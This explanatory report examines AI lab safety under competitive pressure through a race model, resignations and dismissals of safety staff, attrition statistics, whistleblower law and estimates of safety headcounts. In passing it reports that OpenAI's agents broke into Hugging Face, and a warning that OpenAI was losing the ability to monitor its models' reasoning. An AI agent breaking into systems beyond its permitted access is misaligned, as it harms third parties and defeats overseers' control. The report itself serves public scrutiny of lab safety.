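The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as d / e, its lead divided by the enmity (up to the maximum of 1), without giving its rival a reason to cut corners and pass it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, that level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. If the lead also doubles, the chance returns to 50 percent.

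All the teams in this model care equally about disaster, so the differences in safety come entirely from how close the race is and how much the teams mind losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, giving the teams more information about one another's capabilities also increased the danger.

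The model has a single prize and no regulators, and safety never helps a team win. Real labs sell to customers who dislike unreliable products, and Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward trustworthy systems. The model's result is a reason not to infer indifference from low safety spending, but nobody has measured how closely the labs' situation resembles the model.

*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that lab executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own, and are asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company dropped its general pledge to pause because of competition. He told Time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If they are right, a government has little reason to rely on voluntary promises,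 even from a lab it believes is sincere.

### The argument for staying ahead

In the race model, only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, so a careful team that finishes second does not make the outcome safer. Anthropic makes a related argument about itself. In 2023 it already believed that it had to build advanced models to lead on safety, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from the premise that many organisations can build powerful AI and that the danger depends on how they build it. He argues that a responsible lab can then improve the others by example, which he calls a "race to the top".

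This could work through recruitment. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei says such effects are much stronger when the company is at the frontier.

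Anthropic made the commercial version of the case to investors. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which an American company must file before it can sell shares to the public. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In the earlier draft that Wang and Soni describe, the company called a continuous series of overlapping releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". The company also conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

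Companies list every serious risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about competition is routine. Anthropic also later delayed its next model, which fits poorly with a refusal to slow down on its own.

A blunter version of the argument appears in a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin says that Anthropic commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety that six companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). This report has the remark only from Calvin's list, which omits the sentences around it. Amodei did not deny it. According to Mowshowitz, he included it among three items that Anthropic could have handled better, but defended the strategy behind it.

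Taken literally, the remark claims more than Amodei's argument supports. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei accepts that a lab can run the race to the top from second or joint first place. The recruitment example requires a lab that talented people want to join, and several labs fit that description. So the argument gives Anthropic a stronger reason to stay close to the front than to be first.

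The argument that a careful lab does good by keeping up also makes Anthropic's spending harder to interpret, because a careful lab and a lab that only wants to win would both spend heavily on capability research. The columnist Parmy Olson calls the reasoning "unfalsifiable circular logic" in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*. That goes slightly too far. In the race model, a lead makes the world safer because the leader uses it for safety. A lab that sincerely holds this view should therefore sometimes give up part of its lead, while one that uses it as an excuse will always find a reason not to. Amodei says that Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026, and that this probably used up much of a lead of several months.

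### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, thinks Anthropic has been too reluctant to give up its lead and has made the race worse. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team before resigning in 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But Zarkesh thinks this sincerity leads to the problem, because people who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety.

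According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh says Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers models to learn from through distillation (training one model on another's answers), and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement.

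The letter's most original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of others, because it justifies its speed partly by saying that they can't be trusted to lead. In the race model, such distrust corresponds to higher enmity, which lowers the level of safety the leader can maintain. Zarkesh adds that distrust makes agreements to slow down harder to reach.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September after four months, similarly described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pressing on, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure would lead to.

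Zarkesh's account of how colleagues reasoned deserves weight, because Zarkesh spent nearly two years inside the company. The claim that Anthropic sped up the whole race is harder to support, because it requires an estimate of how fast OpenAI, Google and Chinese labs would have moved without Anthropic, and Zarkesh gives none in the letter. Those companies had strong reasons of their own to hurry, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had sold anything to the public. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving capability researchers to safety.

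Zarkesh's better example of trust is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs usually guard these figures closely, and could use them to set a shared limit on progress. Zarkesh admits that OpenAI may favour such a limit because it would suit its competitive position. In the race model, knowing exactly how close a rival is can also make the race more dangerous if there is no agreement to slow down.

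### Comparing labs under the same pressure

People who judge labs by conduct can answer the pressure objection well by comparing labs in similar situations. In the worked example, if both labs have close rivals and lose 6 units for each point, the careful lab chooses 10 percent and the less careful one 3.3 percent. Their shares differ by three to one, the same ratio as the values they place on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for many of the same customers and researchers, so a large difference between them is more informative than a difference between any of them and a lab that is far behind.

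Following one lab over time avoids differences between labs, such as legal structure and ways of counting staff, but the pressure on the lab may change. If the cost of each point doubles from 6 to 12, the careful lab's share falls from 10 to 5 percent although it cares as much as before. The less careful lab's share also halves, from 3.3 to 1.7 percent. It therefore helps to compare how several labs change over the same period. If all the leading labs halve their safety share in the same year, growing competition could explain it. If three halve it and a fourth cuts it by nine tenths, competition alone is a poor explanation for the fourth lab's cut, unless something has happened to that lab in particular.

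These comparisons solve only part of the problem, because no two labs face quite the same pressure. Google can pay for DeepMind's research from its advertising business, while Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by June 2026 and OpenAI also depends on outside money. Labs also differ in their beliefs. The value of 60 or 20 units in the example depends on how much a lab cares about harm, how likely it thinks harm is, and how much it expects safety research to help.

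Labs also create some of the pressure themselves. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Such contracts make any later slowdown more expensive. When a lab says it can't afford to give more to safety, outsiders can fairly ask which of its own decisions made that true. But a careful lab that believed it had to stay near the front would have needed the computing power too, so outsiders can't tell from the contracts alone why Anthropic signed them.

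## What resignations by safety staff show

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 over concerns about OpenAI's governance, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Resignations have since become the most visible evidence outsiders have about the labs. Fortune (2026) described a September 2026 resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from leading labs since 2023.

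The table lists the best-known departures. Some of the people who left, such as Coxon, did not work on safety. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

| Date | Who left | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Anthropic's future founders, OpenAI | Concerns about governance | They started a rival lab |
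| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI | Gave up equity so that he could criticise the company |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | Gave no complaint, and said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI | Founded a start-up to build safe superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, joint head of Superalignment, OpenAI | Safety had come second to products | Joined Anthropic's safety research; OpenAI pointed to safety work across the company |
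| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder and alignment lead, OpenAI | Wanted to concentrate on alignment | Joined Anthropic, then a start-up in February 2025 |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic | Felt pressure to set aside what matters most | Planned to study poetry |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, research scientist, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI did not answer a request for comment |
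| June 2026 | Alex Turner, safety researcher, Google DeepMind | Google's deal with the Pentagon | Had no new job a month later; Google said it had been receptive to his ideas |
| August–September 2026 | Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, AGI safety researchers, Google DeepMind | Danger from superintelligent AI | Engels joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, researcher on model training, Anthropic | Labs are racing and gambling with people's lives | Two serving team leaders at Anthropic backed his warning |
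| October 2026 | David Robinson, safety transparency lead, OpenAI | A culture too hasty for dangerous technology | OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to |

### What leavers saw and what they believe

People who resign usually describe what they saw inside the company and add their view of how dangerous AI is. Only what they saw is evidence about that particular lab. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone could leave any lab for that reason, whether or not the lab takes safety seriously, so the belief is almost no evidence either way.

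In a remark quoted in Lawfare, Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" to get its research done. He led the team, so he knew what it had asked for and what it got, and OpenAI could have contradicted him from its own records. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike's account doesn't establish the Lawfare article's conclusion that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously, because a company that took the risk seriously but had too few chips might also have left his team short.

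Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. This too is testimony about one lab, and it is harder to check because he named no paper that OpenAI had blocked. Sharma was vaguer, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026) without identifying a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. Hitzig made a specific complaint, but about privacy and manipulation. She argued that using people's most candid conversations to sell advertisements would give OpenAI a reason to influence those people.

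Turner's account is the most detailed. He spent months trying to stop Google from giving its models to the Pentagon without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a petition that gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two and a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight mechanisms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed the proposal to senior policy staff. Turner says the proposal had produced no result by the time Google signed with the Pentagon, although senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign.

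The contract supports much of his complaint. According to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, it states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner's claim that Google accepted a deal "without restrictions" therefore overstates the wording but fairly describes what Google can enforce. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesman said the company had been receptive to his ideas. That is compatible with Turner's account, since managers can welcome a proposal and never act on it. His evidence shows how Google behaves when a powerful customer wants fewer limits, but reveals little about its alignment research.

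Coxon's resignation reached a far larger audience, with his post getting more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios. He had spent three years on training methods, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but were racing anyway. Having worked at both companies, he could compare their staff's attitudes, but he did not describe a skipped test or a refused request.

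His most useful observation was that executives sound measured in the press but admit to fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. These replies are good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is real and not a sales technique, but they don't show much about what the company will give up because of it.

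Engels and Chughtai also gave reasons that apply to every lab. Engels said he had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai called on AI companies in general to slow down and coordinate, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).

### Robinson on OpenAI's safety culture

Robinson's resignation is harder to attribute to a general fear of AI, because he is not especially worried about extinction, in Mowshowitz's reading. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current framework for severe risks and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches. He gave his reasons for leaving in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

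Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports his view that this no longer suits systems as capable as today's. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his objection that it relies on "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". If a company can't undo the harm from losing control of a model, it can't learn from the first accident. He wants labs to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

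He doubts that regulation alone would achieve this, and thinks labs also need a different culture. He asks them to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wants new science to show that models will choose safely when nobody is watching, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

The essay set off an argument about whether iterative deployment had ever been sensible, and Mowshowitz reprints parts of it. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, regretted helping to spread the idea. He objected to companies releasing products with known flaws, because this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" told him not to regret it and called the approach a success, because if people discover that further scaling is too dangerous, they will have learned it from using real systems. Brundage replied that people mean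 many different things by "iterative deployment". He had no regrets if it only meant getting some experience of real use, but he thought it had also given "license to sloppiness". They disagree partly about what the term means and partly about how much each release taught OpenAI that it could not have learned beforehand.

Robinson's firsthand evidence in the essay is narrower. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. One employee can't know every colleague's background at a large company, but OpenAI could easily rebut the claim by naming such people. Joshua Achiam, who still works there, instead called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He added that practices good enough for the models of 2025 had become inadequate, which makes the failing more recent than the word "broken" suggests. OpenAI replied that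 it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage.

Robinson's evidence is more relevant to whether OpenAI does enough for safety than to how much it is willing to sacrifice. A company could give up a lot of money for safety and still lack people who know how to run a dangerous plant.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had openly criticised AI development while working there. On 11 September, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

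OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a note on 9 October, its research leaders said the firings were not about raising safety concerns and described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. Financial Express prints the note in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI did not explain the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

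The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He says a manager told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.

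Their joint letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, adds that they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They say Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to an executive herself. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter also says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

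OpenAI has the records that might show why the researchers were dismissed, while the researchers can report only what they did and what managers told them. A lab committed to safety would dismiss people who seriously mishandled its secrets, but a lab that wanted to silence critics could dismiss them and give the same reason. Dismissing three prominent safety advocates at once is still somewhat more likely at a lab that wants to silence critics, so the dismissals count modestly against OpenAI.

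Many outsiders give more weight to OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers because of an earlier case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the leak was a pretext for punishing him after he took security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds the three more believable partly because of this case, though he accepts that OpenAI may have good legal reasons for saying little. They had asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors, make sure its models can still be monitored and protect open discussion. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so in any case. He suggests watching whether it now publishes clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

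### How unusual the 2024 exodus was

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained, which means about 14, or 47 percent, had left. He was a critic who had himself left in April, so his count needs checking, but the published names roughly support it. Goldman names eight people who left besides Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* adds five from earlier in the year, for a total of 16. One of those five worked on policy, and OpenAI reportedly fired two others, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The other 13 resigned and were close to safety research.

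Some people leave any company in any year. If each of the 30 had an independent 20 percent chance of leaving, the expected number of leavers would be 30 × 0.2 = 6. The chance that exactly k leave is

C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30 − k),

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30. Adding this up from k = 14 to k = 30 gives 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. With 13 leavers in place of 14 the chance is still only 0.3 percent.

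The result depends on the attrition rate. Twenty percent is a plausible annual rate, but these exits happened over about eight months.

| Attrition over the period | Expected leavers | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (20% a year, over eight months) | 4 | 0.002% |
| 20% | 6 | 0.09% |
| 30% | 9 | 4% |

The calculation also assumes that people decided independently, which is certainly false here. The researchers knew one another, shared managers and had all lived through the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI also dissolved Superalignment in the middle of the period. Suppose instead that the 30 people formed five groups of six, and that each group, independently of the others, had a 20 percent chance of leaving together. The expected number of leavers would still be 6, but 14 or more would leave whenever at least three groups did. The probability of that is 5.8 percent,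 more than 60 times the earlier figure.

News coverage also skews the evidence, because journalists write about the team that lost half its members and ignore the teams that lost a tenth. If there are 50 teams of 30 people, and each person independently has a 20 percent chance of leaving, the chance that at least one team loses 14 or more is about 4 percent.

Ordinary turnover, with 14 people leaving for unrelated reasons, is therefore a very poor explanation. A shared cause probably drove many of the exits. It could have been lost trust in the leadership, the end of their team, an attractive offer from Anthropic or some mixture, and the test can't distinguish between these. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" and suspected that they shared his worries, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

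### Other staff and other labs

Published retention rates suggest that 20 percent yearly attrition was a fair assumption for OpenAI. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that follows careers through online data, estimated what share of each lab's hires were still there after two years. If people leave at a steady rate, yearly attrition is 1 minus the square root of that share.

| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied yearly attrition |
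|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

In less than a year, OpenAI's AGI safety staff left at more than twice the company's usual yearly rate. The company-wide figures cover every kind of employee, though, and safety researchers at OpenAI may differ from its sales staff in age, savings and job offers. Anthropic's high retention counts slightly in its favour, but employees also stay when their company's shares are rising quickly.

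A better comparison would be with capability researchers of similar seniority at the same lab in the same months. Capability researchers also leave. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left abruptly in autumn 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Fortune (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer was leaving Google for a second time in June 2026, two years after the company rehired him in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Some of the turnover among safety staff comes from the same competition for talent, but outsiders can't work out how much without dated staff lists.

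### Who can afford to speak

OpenAI's exit terms distorted the evidence from resignations for years. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or disclose the promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, some signed by senior executives.

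Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise in return, and dropped that promise from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had to keep confidential information private, so they can say that a decision was reckless but often can't publish the internal memo that would prove it.

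Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would drop them from its standard agreement and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Silence or politeness before that summer is therefore hard to interpret. William Saunders left Superalignment in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. In August he and Kokotajlo wrote to a Californian senator that OpenAI's objections to a safety bill did "not seem in good faith", so it would have been wrong to count his February answer as neutral. Sutskever's warm farewell may have been sincere, but it too came before OpenAI released people from the terms.

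Money also affects who leaves. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Kokotajlo gave up his equity at OpenAI. These financial sacrifices make it much more likely that both meant what they wrote, but don't show that they were right about the labs. Colleagues who share their worries may stay because they have a mortgage and unvested shares.

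Other staff make money by leaving. Turner wrote that people who leave a top lab usually go to another and "rack up a huge bonus that way". He had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay. A researcher who resigns over safety and joins a rival on higher pay may be entirely sincere, but an outsider can't tell whether safety or pay motivated the move.

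The press gives more attention to dramatic exits. Tech Brew grouped Sharma and Hitzig with others under the label "loud quitting", though Sharma was worried about a world in crisis and Hitzig about advertising. Quieter changes can matter more. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela ran OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks until spring 2025, when he gave up the role to become an intern on a healthcare team. Obsolete reports that he announced the change on LinkedIn some weeks later. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had moved to work on AI reasoning without a public announcement. Neither left OpenAI, so counting resignations would miss both changes.

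Even a departure that reporters notice may come without a stated reason. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The timing alone doesn't show whether he objected to the merger.

### Why few resignations may mean little

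The economist Albert Hirschman asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to try voice first.

When an organisation's strongest critics leave, the pressure on it to improve can weaken. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the managers could ignore the rest. A lab that loses its most critical safety researchers may similarly see few resignations over the next few years. That would show only that the people most likely to resign had already left.

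Hirschman also described members who can't escape an organisation's failures by leaving it. If a safety researcher fears a catastrophe, leaving the lab won't protect them from it, so they have a reason to stay and try to prevent it. Hirschman saw the same reasoning among American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters and could predict and discount their objections.

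If nobody resigns from a lab, its staff may be content, but they may also be frightened, waiting for shares to vest, or hoping to do more good by staying. Outsiders can learn more by also looking at how freely current employees criticise the company. Hubinger and Marks endorsed Coxon's warning under their own names while leading teams at Anthropic, which suggests that speaking out was fairly safe there. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of several labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Wang guessed that they were 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the frontier labs.

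At OpenAI, too, Korbak and his colleagues had spoken freely until October. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they made speaking out look riskier to other employees. Wang told those still at the company that "you could be next, without being told why". If public criticism from OpenAI's staff now fades, that would not be a sign that the staff are happier.

Turner and Robinson fit Hirschman's account in different ways. Turner tried voice for months and left when it failed. Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a different culture, but considered this next to impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026). Silence before a resignation can also be informative in hindsight. Transformer notes that Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe apparently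 did not sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return, and all four had left by May 2024.

### The right to warn and the law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 withheld their names. They argued that labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws offered limited help because they focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

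They asked the labs for four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism of the company over risk;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let employees discuss risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

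Part of this has been law in California since January 2026, under SB 53. A developer of frontier models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

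The law protects fewer people than its purpose suggests, because it covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably leaves out a researcher such as Coxon who trained models. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak says he lost his job for talking to METR, and this part of the law would give that conduct little protection.

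The European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers or violations of federal law. Such laws would make resignations easier to interpret, because fewer people would have to leave before they could speak up.

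### When departures tell outsiders more

Accounts from two people who saw the same thing from different positions are much better evidence than an account from one. Suppose that if a lab skipped a safety test, a witness has a 60 percent chance of reporting it, and that if the lab ran the test, the witness has a 10 percent chance of reporting that it was skipped. An observer who began at even odds would be 86 percent sure that the lab skipped the test after one report and 97 percent sure after a second, independent one. If the second person is only repeating the first, the observer should stay at 86 percent.

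A joint letter with three signatures is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Achiam's partial agreement with Robinson is stronger evidence, because Achiam still works at OpenAI and had an obvious reason to disagree. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is stronger for the same reason.

Documents reduce the need to rely on anyone's word. Former OpenAI employees could have argued with the company about their exit terms for years, but OpenAI changed the terms within days of Piper obtaining the documents. The dispute over the three dismissals remains unresolved largely because Korbak has nothing in writing and OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings.

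A move to a rival lab's safety team narrows the possible reasons for leaving. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that Leike went on to do safety research at Anthropic. He had evidently not tired of the subject or decided that nobody should build advanced AI, which makes his complaint about OpenAI's priorities a better explanation for his departure. Schulman made the same move three months later, but he said that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment. He left Anthropic after about six months. Without a specific complaint, such a move may show little more than a preference for other work or other colleagues.

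Engels turned down both Anthropic and OpenAI when he left Google DeepMind for METR. If more safety researchers refuse every lab, their choices will be evidence about the industry as a whole but will not help rank the companies in it.

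## What counts of safety staff show

Labs don't publish how many people they employ on safety, so outsiders have to estimate the number. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four labs for figures. They declined, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count them. Her column, which Mint republished, reports 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Together the four labs had an estimated 11,000 or more employees, which puts safety staff at about 3.4 percent.

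### How Glass.ai made its count

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, including aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Many researchers at these companies have the uninformative title "member of technical staff", so the firm looked at them too. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws.

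Some of these choices push the count up. A bug bounty participant may never have been an employee, and a fellow may leave after a few months. Because profiles go out of date, the search can also count people who have left or moved to other work. Other errors push the count down. The search will miss people with no public profile, people whose profile doesn't mention safety, and engineers on product teams who spend part of their week on safety. Olson expected the count to miss some relevant staff at every lab.

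OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told her the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

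The labs are probably right that the count is too low, because they know about staff whom a web search can't find. But safety staff would make up 10 percent of the four workforces only if Glass.ai had missed about 730 of them, or two out of every three. The labs' replies don't rule that out, and any lab could have settled the question for its own workforce by giving its number of safety staff and defining who counts as one.

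The labs' refusal to give a count of their safety staff is weak evidence about their priorities. Olson takes it as a sign that safety may not be the priority they claim, and a lab with an impressive count would have a reason to publish it. But labs are secretive about most things, and any count would start an argument about whom to include. The refusal also doesn't help rank the labs, since none of them gave a count.

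Anthropic's share seems to have been slightly above average. The company had around 3,000 employees, according to The Information's chart of its organisation, last updated in May 2026, so its 119 safety staff would be about 4 percent. That leaves 254 safety staff among roughly 8,000 people at the other three labs, or 3.2 percent. The difference would disappear if Glass.ai had missed 66 more safety staff at those three labs combined than at Anthropic. The count is therefore much stronger evidence that safety staff are a small minority at all four labs than that one lab has proportionally more of them.

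Even a perfect count would measure people rather than results. Olson gives two examples of how few people do the work that earns the companies praise. A core team of about a dozen, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, and one person was the main author of Claude's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. But the protein research won a Nobel Prize, so it also shows how much a very small team can achieve.

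### How the definition changes the share

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups the company's safety goals under four headings: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Policy work promotes ways for governments to manage AI risks across the industry. A critic who counts only alignment researchers will get a much lower total than a company that counts everyone working under the four headings.

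An invented lab shows how much the count of safety staff depends on which groups are included. It has 4,000 employees, 2,000 of them technical staff. It employs 80 alignment researchers, 80 engineers on safeguards against misuse, 120 security engineers, 40 policy staff and 160 content moderators. Each row of the table adds one group to the row above.

| Who counts as safety staff | Total | Share of all employees | Share of technical staff |
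|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 80 | 2% | 4% |
| + safeguards engineers | 160 | 4% | 8% |
| + security engineers | 280 | 7% | 14% |
| + policy staff | 320 | 8% | Not technical |
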